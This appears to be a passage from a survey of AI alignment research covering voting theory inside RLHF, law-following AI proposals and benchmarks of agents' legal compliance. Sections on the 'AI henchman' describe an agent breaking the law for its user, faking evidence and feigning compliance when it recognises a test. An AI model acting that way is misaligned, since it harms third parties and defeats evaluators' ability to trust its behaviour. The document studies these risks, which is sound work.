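| 4 | A | C | B |
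| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses majority contests, in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These results form a cycle, so the method discards the narrowest, A's win over B, and B comes first.

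If A, B and C were three answers to a question about drug policy, the developer's choice of method would determine which one the model gave. Arrow's theorem covers only methods that work from rankings, and it doesn't show that all methods are equally bad. RLHF usually collects less information than full rankings, since each annotator compares only a small fraction of the possible answers. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, proved similar impossibility results for methods that use only a random sample of people's preferences.

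### The voting rule inside RLHF

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of the theorem that links Bradley–Terry training to the Borda count. Fix one prompt and allow each answer any score. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of people who prefer answer $y$ to answer $z$, and let $D(z)$ be the probability that $z$ comes up for comparison. Write $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, so that the Bradley–Terry model predicts a share of $\sigma(r(y) - r(z))$. Training chooses the scores $r$ that minimise

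$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y,z} D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

Differentiating with respect to one answer's score gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y) \sum_z D(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big].$$

At the minimum this is zero for every answer, so

$$\sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

The left side is the Borda score of $y$, its actual average win rate, and the right side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict. The fitted scores therefore reproduce every answer's average win rate, even if they mispredict each pair.

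If we define $f(t) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(t - r(z))$, the equation becomes $\text{Borda}(y) = f(r(y))$, with the same $f$ for every answer. Since $f$ increases with $t$, one answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

Researchers have discovered this equation several times. Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952 and Ford in 1957, and two more authors restated it by 1983. All of them assumed that a single set of scores had generated the results, such as the fixed strengths of players in a tournament. Anderson and others published a version close to the modern one in 2009, and Siththaranjan and others restated it for RLHF. For eight decades, the equation was a fact about rating competitors. The mathematics barely changed when it was applied to AI, but the disagreement it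 averages over is now between people about values.

The result means that developers' training favours answers that do fairly well against most others, even if another answer has more devoted supporters. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring compromise, and mention the traditional complaint that it rewards blandness. Whether that is a fault depends on the request. Most people may want a bland answer from a chatbot about abortion, but they probably don't want a bland short story.

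### Near-copies that change the winner

The Borda count violates Arrow's fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is awkward for language models. Suppose three of five annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and two prefer B to A, so A wins. The developer then adds B′, a slightly clumsier version of B, and everyone ranks it just below B. B now wins, although no annotator has changed their preference between A and B.

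| Answer | Three annotators | Two annotators | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | Third | 6 |
| B | Second | First | 7 |
| B′ | Third | Second | 2 |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. B gets five points for beating its own clumsier version, while A gets only three for beating it. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B 0.31 above A. These scores predict that people choose B over A 58 percent of the time, when the true figure is 40 percent.

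Near-copies are common because developers often get the candidate answers from a language model, which may express the same idea in several slightly different ways. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that adding near-copies can substantially change the scores from standard RLHF, and proposed a correction. Their method treats all possible answers as points on a map, with similar answers close together. An answer's weight is the chance that it is the nearest candidate to a random point on the map, so two near-copies share the weight that one of them would have had alone. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the weights of both answers.

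This weighting still leaves B ahead of A in the example. If A has half the weight and B and B′ have a quarter each, B's weighted win rate is 57.5 percent and A's is 55 percent, counting each answer as tied with itself. Procaccia and colleagues assume that people feel almost the same about answers that are close together on the map, so annotators should split nearly evenly between two near-copies. All five annotators prefer B to B′, so B′ isn't a near-copy in this sense, however similar the wording.

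The correction does work in another case. Four annotators rank A first, B second and C third, and one ranks B first, C second and A third. A has 8 points, B has 6 and C has 1. If three paraphrases of C are added, and everyone likes them exactly as much as C, each one gives B five more points but A only four, because one annotator prefers C to A. B then leads A by 21 points to 20. Under the correction, C and its paraphrases share C's original weight, and A leads again.

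The developer still has to supply a good map. A map that put "take these tablets with food" beside "never take these tablets with food" would treat opposite advice as duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues tested their method on answers to a single prompt, using language models as annotators and neural networks to approximate the scores. Near-copies changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones, which supports the theorem, but the test was small and used no human annotators.

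According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. In doing so, they unintentionally apply the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A would have kept its lead over B under this rule, since it beats both B and B′ by three votes to two. But the rule ignores the size of each majority, so 51 percent counts as much as 99 percent.

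### Unanimous preferences that training can reverse

If a reward model could score each answer separately, RLHF would always respect a unanimous preference, because an answer that everyone prefers to another has the higher Borda score. But a real reward model can't do this. Ge and colleagues studied a simple model that scores an answer by adding up its features, each multiplied by a fixed weight.

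An invented example, adapted from their proof, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the model's only inputs are the numbers of technical terms and examples in an answer. Eighty percent of annotators like both, and value an example four times as much as a technical term. The other 20 percent like examples, but dislike technical terms twice as much as they like examples. Every annotator compares every pair of answers.

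| Answer | Technical terms | Examples | Rank for 80% | Rank for 20% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 42 | 20 | 1 | 4 | 1.75 |
| X | 22 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 1.23 |
| Y | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.03 |

Everyone prefers Z to Y, yet Y gets the higher score. The best-fitting weights are about 0.026 for a technical term and 0.033 for an example, so Y's two terms outweigh Z's one example. Five of the six pairs include W or X, and these pairs largely determine the weights. A fairly high weight on technical terms helps predict that most people prefer W to X. The comparison between Y and Z would favor a lower weight on technical terms, but the two answers differ so little that it barely affects the fit.

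Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with a wide class of training objectives, including Bradley–Terry, so switching to another standard objective won't prevent it. The same objectives can also fail to return a ranking that matches the majority preference on every pair, even when a linear score could reproduce that ranking. They designed a rule based on Copeland's that respects both unanimous and majority preferences in these cases.

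It is less clear how often the failure matters. In the example, Y and Z are both poor answers, and the gap between them is tiny. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the proof itself relies on two answers that differ by a vanishingly small amount. Developers also often train the features together with the weights, which the linear model leaves out. However, Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the failure to richer models in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines what would be lost by imposing the two conditions anyway. Annotators will rarely be unanimous, but unanimity is the clearest signal they can give, and a developer would be right to worry about a method that can reverse it.

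### What comparisons hide about strength of feeling

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much value people can lose as a result. They assume that each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1. An alignment method's "distortion" is the worst possible ratio of the best average value a model could achieve to the average it does achieve. A distortion of 2 means that people could get half the value that was possible.

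They also assume that each person chooses according to her own Bradley–Terry model, with a number $\beta$ that measures how reliably choices follow values. At $\beta = 5$, someone choosing between answers worth 1 and 0 picks the better one 99 percent of the time, but only 62 percent of the time if the answers are worth 0.1 and 0.

This is enough to hide a very good answer. Suppose 20 percent of people value answer S at 1 and all other answers at 0. The other 80 percent value S at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When $\beta = 5$, S wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. The data look as if everyone were indifferent, but S is worth 0.2 on average and the others only 0.08. With a hundred answers, a method that uses one comparison per person has at most a 1 percent chance of picking S.

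Gölz and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

For the Borda count, they prove that the distortion is at most the square of this number.

| $\beta$ | Best possible guarantee | Proven limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
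| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably. How often someone picks the answer she prefers indicates how strongly she prefers it, so someone who always picks it gives no sign of whether she cares a lot or a little. The limit for Borda may be too pessimistic, but Gölz and colleagues also prove that its distortion is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, which is roughly double the best possible.

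RLHF in practice can do much worse, because developers also limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. Suppose there are three answers, J, K and L, again with $\beta = 5$. Ninety-seven percent of people value L at 1, J at 0.2 and K at 0. The other 3 percent value K at 1 and both J and L at 0. If nearly all comparisons involve L, K gets a higher score than J, because K beats L 3.6 percent of the time and J beats L only 3.2 percent of the time. If the original model almost never writes L and training can't change that much, RLHF pushes the model towards K, even though J is worth more than six times as much to the average person.

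Gölz and colleagues prove that such losses can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Their proof assumes that annotators see a very different mix of answers from the one the starting model produces, and they leave open what happens when the mixes match. Haghtalab has since co-written a follow-up whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner", so the worst case may not be representative of ordinary cases.

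The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranked language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' choices. Its top model could be considerably less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. Gölz and colleagues were particularly concerned that the site showed users new and highly ranked models more often, because some ways of choosing which models to pair remove the limit on the possible loss in usefulness.

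All of this treats the highest average as the goal, which is a value judgment. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but many people would think the first is fairer. One comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what different types of people prefer, so a developer could learn a good deal by asking each annotator a second question and keeping the two replies linked.

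### Nash learning and lotteries

When majority preferences form a cycle, any single winner loses to another answer in a majority vote. A "maximal lottery" instead picks the answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery beats it on average. Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

For the 23 voters in Conitzer and colleagues' example, the maximal lottery gives B a probability of 7/11, A 3/11 and C 1/11. Against an opponent that always plays A, B loses by 1 vote and C wins by 7, so the average margin is

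$$\frac{7}{11}\times(-1) + \frac{3}{11}\times 0 + \frac{1}{11}\times 7 = 0.$$

The lottery also draws against B and against C. It is the best strategy in a game like rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs are the majority margins.

Rémi Munos and others proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which applies this to training. The developer trains a model to produce answers that people would prefer, on average, to those of any rival model, without fitting a score. In practice, the developer trains it against versions of itself. For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and no limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, the result is exactly the maximal lottery.

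Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion. Let $\pi$ be the trained model, $\pi^\star$ the model that people would value most, and $U$ the average value of a model's answers. Since $\pi$ does at least as well as any rival, it wins at least half of its comparisons against $\pi^\star$. A straight-line bound on the Bradley–Terry curve then gives

$$0 \le P(\pi \succ \pi^\star) - \tfrac{1}{2} \le \beta\left[\tfrac{1}{4}U(\pi) - \ell\, U(\pi^\star)\right], \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta) - \frac{1}{2}}{\beta}.$$

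Rearranging gives $U(\pi^\star)/U(\pi) \le 1/(4\ell)$, which equals the best possible guarantee. The proof for Borda has to use the straight-line bound twice, so its upper bound is the square of this one. The argument for Nash learning also holds when there is a limit on how far the model may move, as long as the same limit applies to its rivals, because $\pi^\star$ is then still one of the rivals it has to match.

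Nash learning also handles the five annotators well. A beats both B and B′, so the lottery always picks A, whether or not B′ is on the list. Halpern and colleagues report that exact duplicates never matter, but that near-copies can change the lottery in other cases, however close they are to the original.

A more serious objection is that the lottery mixes answers only when the majority preferences form a cycle or tie. If 51 percent of people prefer one answer to every alternative, the lottery always chooses that answer, whatever the other 49 percent prefer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes representing groups in proportion to their size instead. That may suit political questions, but it would be a bad way to answer questions of fact, because a mistaken minority should not get a share of the answers.

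### From theorems to trained models

AI researchers have adapted the assumptions of these mathematical results to RLHF instead of just borrowing the terms, but most of the results cover only one prompt and a fixed list of answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's warning that elections have a definite set of candidates, whereas a language model can write an unlimited number of answers and changes as developers collect more data.

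Sparse data is another difficulty. Qiu calculated how many sampled judgments a method needs before it reflects the wider population. For questions with two options, the number is at most about

$$\frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\,V\left(\log V + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error, $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and $V$ measures how many different patterns of decisions the model could fit. Halving the error requires more than four times as many judgments. A flexible model also needs more of them, since it can more easily fit the sample without fitting the population. For a large neural network, $V$ is probably so big that the formula demands far more comparisons than any developer collects. Such networks often generalise well anyway, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

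*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) tested some of the theory experimentally. It started from the fact that a chatbot often knows something about its user, for example from saved instructions, and can give different people different answers. Its method learns from one comparison per person and gives every group on a chosen list the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. The groups can overlap, so a user might count as both a parent and someone who works from home.

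One experiment used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 different characters and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Brodkey and colleagues turned the ratings into comparisons, trained each method on those, and used ratings they had held back to measure the distortion for the group that fared worst:

| Method | Coffee | Blue sky |
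|---|---|---|
| Group-based method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| The new algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Equal chance for every option, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee experiment, the worst-off group did better with a random cup than with Nash learning. This is consistent with the theorem, whose guarantee covers only the average over everyone and can do little for a group with unusual tastes. On the blue-sky question, random choice did badly, partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

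The losses were also much smaller than the theoretical worst cases. The simulated raters always chose the option they had rated higher, and there is no theoretical guarantee for that case. With noisier choices, at $\beta = 4$, the group-based method had a distortion of 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 for the blue-sky answers, compared with a theoretical upper limit of about 2.07, given enough data.

These experiments test lotteries over four coffees and six fixed answers, not trained language models, so they do not test generalisation to new answers, where the linear model got a unanimous preference wrong. Brodkey and colleagues also chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at some of the data, and different groups might have produced a smaller gain. A stronger test would train several copies of one language model on the same comparisons, each with a different voting rule, then ask people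 who had made none of those comparisons to rate the models' answers to new questions.

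## Designing AI to follow the law, 2022 to 2026

Some researchers want to align AI with the laws and court rulings of democracies, which already have a way to make decisions for millions of people who disagree. Voters elect legislators, who pass laws, and judges decide how the laws apply to particular cases. This approach borrows from law more directly than the 2018 paper on incomplete contracts did, because it uses legal rules themselves as well as ideas about how rules work.

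### Law as information and law as a limit

Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, treats law as information about what people want. Like Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, he starts from the fact that nobody can write instructions for every situation. Lawyers deal with this partly through broad standards, such as a fiduciary duty, which requires a trustee or adviser to put her client's interests first. People learn to apply such a standard to new cases by seeing how courts applied it to old ones, and Nay wants AI systems to learn it the same way. He also wants them to use public law to learn which actions a society accepts in which circumstances.

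Nay considers law a better source of values than surveys, collections of "ethical" examples or the beliefs of AI developers. Those sources have no authoritative way to combine people's views, whereas courts can settle legal disputes. He concedes that law partly reflects who held political power.

In a series of posts on the Alignment Forum in 2022, Cullen O'Keefe, now research director at the Institute for Law & AI, focused on whether an AI system's own behaviour is legal, which Nay's article doesn't assess. In the definition that Nay quotes, a law-following AI is a system designed to comply rigorously with "some defined set of human-originating rules", using lawyers' methods of interpretation.

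Suppose a court has ruled that landlords can't charge tenants for ordinary wear, such as a faded carpet. O'Keefe's system would refuse to make the charge wherever the ruling applies. Nay's system could also use the ruling where it doesn't apply, perhaps as a clue to what people should expect from a friend they lend a flat to. But a system could learn from the law without obeying it, just as a dishonest landlord studies the law to find out what she can get away with.

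O'Keefe's approach has the opposite weakness, since the law leaves most choices open, such as whether an assistant should book a flight to Las Vegas for a man who gambles too much. Law can therefore limit what an AI system does for people, but it provides much less guidance on what the system should aim for.

### From forum posts to a legal proposal

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues turned the posts into a policy proposal. They argue that AI agents should be loyal to their users but refuse to do anything illegal for them. They want governments to require this design, at least where the stakes are high.

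The proposal concerns agents that can do anything a person can do at a computer, as competently as a human expert. No such agent existed when the proposal was written. The paper acknowledges that this definition is too demanding for a statute, because an agent that could do most of these tasks would raise most of the same problems.

Many legal scholars had assumed that programmers would need to translate each law into computer code, which works badly for laws that use vague words like "reasonable". *Law-Following AI* argues that this translation is unnecessary because language models can read laws as written. The evidence was mixed at the time. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82 percent of the time, but language models recalled the right rule only 59 percent of the time. Models have since improved. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on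 law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later model o3 earned several A+ grades.

### One illegal instruction, three agents

Suppose a landlord tells her AI agent to keep a departing tenant's 1,000-dollar deposit by inventing damage to the flat. If the tenant proves the fraud, she has to pay him 3,000 dollars. With a probability $p$ that he proves it, the fraud earns her $1{,}000 - 3{,}000p$ on average. Three kinds of agent would respond differently:

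| Agent | Tenant has a 10% chance of proving it | Tenant has a 50% chance of proving it |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every instruction | Invents the damage, for an average gain of 700 | Invents the damage, for an average loss of 500 |
| Weighs expected penalties | Invents the damage | Returns the deposit |
| Follows the law | Returns the deposit | Returns the deposit |

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever that serves her interests. Such an agent can still be cautious, and they compare it to a drug smuggler who obeys the speed limit.

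The henchman is more dangerous than the 50 percent column suggests. If it can fake photographs that cut the tenant's chances back to 10 percent, the fraud becomes profitable again. Heavier penalties therefore deter the henchman but also give it more reason to hide the evidence. It could also target tenants who are moving abroad and unlikely to sue. A human accomplice might confess in return for a lighter sentence, but an AI henchman faces no sentence, and its owner may be able to erase its memory.

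The henchman reasons like the offender in Becker's economic theory of crime. *Law-Following AI* uses an older version of this figure, the "bad man" imagined by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares only about what the courts would do to him. For its alternative, the paper draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who described people who accept a rule and use it to guide and judge conduct, even if they doubt that it is moral. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to behave like these people, whether or not the agents have attitudes.

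They expect strong demand for AI agents that will break the law for their users, because every legal limit on an agent makes it less useful to its user. Many people who would never hire a criminal might not mind an agent that breaks a few rules. Solving the usual technical alignment problem wouldn't help, since an agent perfectly aligned with a dishonest landlord's intentions would commit fraud for the landlord.

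### Why suing the user may not be enough

O'Keefe and colleagues support making the landlord liable for her agent's wrongs, as employers often are for harm that employees cause at work, but they doubt that liability will be enough. Victims may never discover what an agent did, or may be unable to prove that it caused their loss. Some companies also arrange their finances so that they have little money to pay damages.

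Sometimes the user isn't the main culprit, either. If the landlord had asked only for lower costs and the agent had come up with the fraud on its own, holding her fully responsible would seem unjust.

More than forty scholars debated these questions at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), some of them thought that rules adapted from employers' liability or corporate law could give private companies good enough incentives. Others pointed out that insurers will pay many of the claims against AI companies, which creates moral hazard because insured companies have less reason to be careful. Liability then encourages care only if insurers can price the risks of AI accurately or help their customers reduce them. Insurers have sold cyber insurance for years, but it doesn't seem to have improved their customers'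 security much.

*Law-Following AI* also suggests measures that work without a lawsuit. Regulators could require developers to show that an agent obeys the law before anyone uses it in a sensitive job. Courts could let people cancel contracts that an AI henchman had talked them into. Chip makers could design AI chips that run only certified agents. Any of these would need a reliable test of whether an agent follows the law. Some scholars worry that such rules would favour large established companies, which can afford to comply.

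### Duties without rights

At present, an AI agent can't break the law, because the law imposes duties only on people and on organisations that act through people. *Law-Following AI* proposes a new category, the "legal actor", which has legal duties but needn't have any rights. A small child already has legal rights but few duties, and O'Keefe and colleagues see no reason why an AI agent couldn't have duties without rights, as long as it can reason about the law and adjust its behaviour. They respond to the objection that AI is only a tool by saying that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but that if a knife could recognise a murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

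Many crimes also require a state of mind, such as intent. Fraud normally requires knowingly telling a lie, and philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can know anything. *Law-Following AI* suggests several solutions. A court could infer intent from the agent's instructions, training and written reasoning, much as it infers a person's intent from her actions. Legislators could also write versions of some offences that don't require a state of mind, so that a false statement made to obtain someone's property would count regardless of what the AI system knew or intended.

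In a poll at the workshop, participants split evenly on whether a person's mental state is what she experiences or whatever best explains her behaviour. For AI systems, most chose some form of the second view, though many doubted that AI has mental states at all.

Lawfare reports objections from both sides to treating AI systems as legal actors. Some scholars feared it would draw attention away from the companies that build AI. Others thought duties without rights would be unworkable, since a fair hearing might require a right to a lawyer or an appeal. The workshop report, which O'Keefe helped write, accepts the second objection. A few scholars went further and proposed giving AI systems property rights, so that systems with their own goals would have a reason to trade with people instead of fighting them.

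A new legal category for AI agents with duties of their own may not be necessary. A fine would not deter an agent that owns nothing, so the agent's duty would work mainly by defining what its developer has to build. Legislators could achieve much the same by requiring developers to build agents that refuse to do what would be illegal for a person. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that agents would then be powerful actors with no duties of their own. But a tenant who is owed a deposit would probably care more about getting it back than about who had the legal duty to him.

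### AI agents that work for governments

O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for their proposal is strongest in government. *Law-Following AI* gives the example of a prison warden who permanently damages a prisoner's eyesight by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine. Under American law, the prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the system isn't a legal person, the state may be immune, and the medical staff believed the note.

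Congress could close this gap by letting victims of government AI sue the government directly, as O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest. But the prisoner would receive damages only after he had lost his sight. Taxpayers would also pay those damages, so the risk of a lawsuit might not worry the officials who chose the system.

Another argument is that obedient AI could make it easier to seize power. A president who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. In one of the article's invented scenarios, a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival, and they hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human officers might have disobeyed, and replacing them with software removes this protection unless the software can also refuse.

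Few workshop participants disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. This is the proposal's best-supported claim, but it is more about the weakness of relying on liability than about whether law-following AI is feasible.

Designing AI to follow the law leaves a hard question about whose reading of the law a government agent should follow. An American president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If AI agents must accept them, a president can get an illegal order carried out by attaching a convenient legal opinion, but if agents can reject them, software will sometimes overrule an elected official. If the courts have the final say, one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every agent in the country at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random.

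Designing AI weapons to follow the law raises further difficulties. According to Lawfare, international law mostly regulates how states use weapons and only occasionally how they design them. The law also relies on judgements that are hard to turn into rules, such as whether an attack's military advantage justifies the harm to civilians. A weapon that is too permissive would kill civilians unnecessarily, and one that is too cautious could leave the soldiers who depend on it undefended.

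### Which laws, and how strictly?

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to give priority to constitutional law and the central parts of criminal and tort law (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence), rather than obey every law perfectly. They care much less about jaywalking. They also think an agent should sometimes be able to take an action that may turn out to be illegal, because the law is often unclear and an agent that avoided every legal risk would be useless.

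Even clear laws can cause trouble if agents obey them more strictly than people do. Drivers often resent speed cameras, even if they approve of speed limits. Legislators may also have written some rules expecting officials to enforce them selectively. Lawfare gives the example of European data protection law on the internet, where automated monitoring could enforce rules that officials rarely apply. Millions of agents that followed such rules automatically would have a similar effect.

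An AI agent that tries to obey one law could break another. If it has learned from crime statistics that men commit more violence than women, it might illegally discriminate by refusing a man's request that it would grant to a woman.

If the law requires AI systems to take reasonable care, someone has to define what that means for them. One study discussed at the workshop found that language models' judgments of negligence are similar to those of human jurors. Both are influenced more by how common a precaution is than by its cost and effectiveness, although legal scholars generally think these should matter more. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis suggests a stricter standard, under which an AI system is unreasonable if it causes injuries more often than the average for people and AI systems doing the same thing.

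This standard would tighten over time. Suppose human drivers cause 10 injuries per million trips and AI drivers cause 4 on average. When each group makes half the trips, the combined average is 7, and an AI system that causes 5 is reasonable. Once AI drivers make 90 percent of the trips, the average falls to 4.6 and the same system becomes unreasonable. That seems right for driving, where people can count injuries, but the standard would be hard to apply to legal advice.

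Unjust laws are a more serious problem. An agent that rigorously follows the laws of a dictatorship could be an excellent tool of repression. The argument that law deserves obedience because citizens helped to make it doesn't apply there. Democracies pass bad laws too, and people have sometimes improved the law by breaking it. *Law-Following AI* acknowledges both problems and leaves them for later research. Having agents follow only a narrow list of laws would reduce the danger, since the list could include the ban on murder but leave out bans on criticising the government, which are much more useful to a dictator. But somebody would have to choose the laws on the list, using a standard other than the law itself.

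### Would good values make law unnecessary?

When O'Keefe first posted his idea of designing AI to follow the law, one person replied that good values would make it redundant. They argued that a system that cared about human welfare would already obey every law worth obeying, and that forcing it to obey the others could only make the system worse.

This is correct for a system with perfect values, but nobody knows how to build or recognise one. With an imperfect system, people need limits they can check from the outside. It is much easier to find out whether an agent forged a doctor's note than whether it cares about human welfare.

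O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whose values the system would have. They cite Google's attempt in early 2024 to make its Gemini image generator produce more diverse pictures of people. The generator produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused Google of building its employees' politics into the product. *Law-Following AI* argues that legal limits are more legitimate than moral limits set by a company, because voters had a say in the law. People also agree far more about where to find the law than about where to find moral truth, and courts can settle disputes about the law. O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim that law should be the only limit.

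Some workshop participants preferred fiduciary duties, like the duty of loyalty that Kolt took from the law of agency. They overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the traditional conditions for such duties, since users trust and depend on them. A few wanted AI systems to balance duties to many groups, perhaps including the general public. This could cover harms that no law forbids, but it brings back the difficulties of social choice and so loses much of the clarity that made law attractive.

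### Do AI agents obey the law?

AI companies already tell their models to obey the law, as OpenAI does in its published rules for them. Researchers have begun to test whether the models do so when they act for a user.

In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) placed seven models in imaginary organisations in the European Union and gave them innocent requests that they could carry out legally or illegally, in areas such as data protection, copyright and discrimination. The researchers wrote 60 requests by hand, expanded them to 600 and ran each one ten times. They checked the settings that the model chose in its software tools against a list based on EU law, and failed any trial with an illegal setting.

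| Model | Trials with no illegal setting | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.3% | 46.1 to 64.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.7% | 44.5 to 60.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 40.2 to 58.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 45.4% | 37.4 to 53.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.1% | 36.2 to 54.1 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 40.6% | 32.3 to 49.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 29.0 to 47.3 |

The intervals overlap so much that the models' order means little, and larger models in the Qwen family did no better than the smallest. These rates are alarming for a company that wants to use such an agent, but they don't show that the models prefer to break the law. The models may simply have ignored it. Many of the tools offered a few fixed options, and a model that chose at random between a legal and an illegal one would pass half the time.

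The test also has technical weaknesses. The researchers discarded trials in which a model didn't use the necessary tool, which left only about 30 percent of the trials in the worst-affected category. The models tested are also more than a year old.

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested eleven models released up to December 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. Acting as agents, the models had to choose pictures for a commercial website, for merchandise such as T-shirts, or for a presentation to investors. They chose from 100 public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service and 100 similar copyrighted photographs. A legal choice was always available, but the pictures carried no watermarks, so an agent had to open the file information to see which it could use.

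When the instructions didn't mention copyright, agents and people without legal training chose copyrighted pictures about equally often. This probably reflects carelessness, since someone picking at random would choose a copyrighted picture half the time. The agents did better when told to respect copyright, but they were still substantially more likely than people to choose copyrighted pictures. This second result is more worrying, because the agents had the instruction and a tool for following it.

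Hui and colleagues also added time pressure, or a user who said not to worry about licences. Violations rose among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Proprietary models reacted very differently to the dismissive user.

Reminders helped less in the European test. When Lichkovski and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of the relevant laws, its score barely changed. One possible reason is that the photographs came with a plain copyright notice, whereas the agent had to work out for itself whether and how the European laws applied to its task.

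Neither test included an instruction like the landlord's, where the user profits only if the agent breaks the law. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) comes closer by turning regulations into tasks in which success conflicts directly with compliance. It also puts groups of agents under social pressure and examines every step they take as well as the result. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) recommends other improvements, including more comparisons with people, checks on whether small changes to a test alter its results, and scrutiny by researchers outside the AI companies.

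Better tasks wouldn't solve the problem of feigned compliance. A henchman that recognised a test would return the tenant's deposit to get the job, and it would score the same as an agent that follows the law for its own sake. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to make the test indistinguishable from real work or keep checking the agent's behaviour after the landlord starts using it.

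## Legal interpretation as a method for applying written AI rules, 2022 to 2026

An AI agent that reliably obeys a rule still has to work out what the rule means. This applies to statutes and to the rules AI companies write, many of which are vaguer than any law. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models, for example, favours replies that pose less of a threat to humanity. Anthropic could not foresee every conversation in which a model would apply the constitution, so the model has to interpret it, as a judge interprets a broadly worded law.

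In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method of training a model using a written set of principles called a constitution. In the first stage, a model answers potentially harmful requests, criticises each answer against a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. The developers then train a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better follows a randomly chosen principle. These choices replace the human comparisons used in RLHF. In both stages a model must interpret the principles, and its interpretation affects how the finished model behaves.

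### An ambulance in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the difficulty with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it's less clear whether it covers roller skates. An ambulance on its way to a collapsed jogger raises a different difficulty, because it is obviously a vehicle but hardly anyone would want to keep it out.

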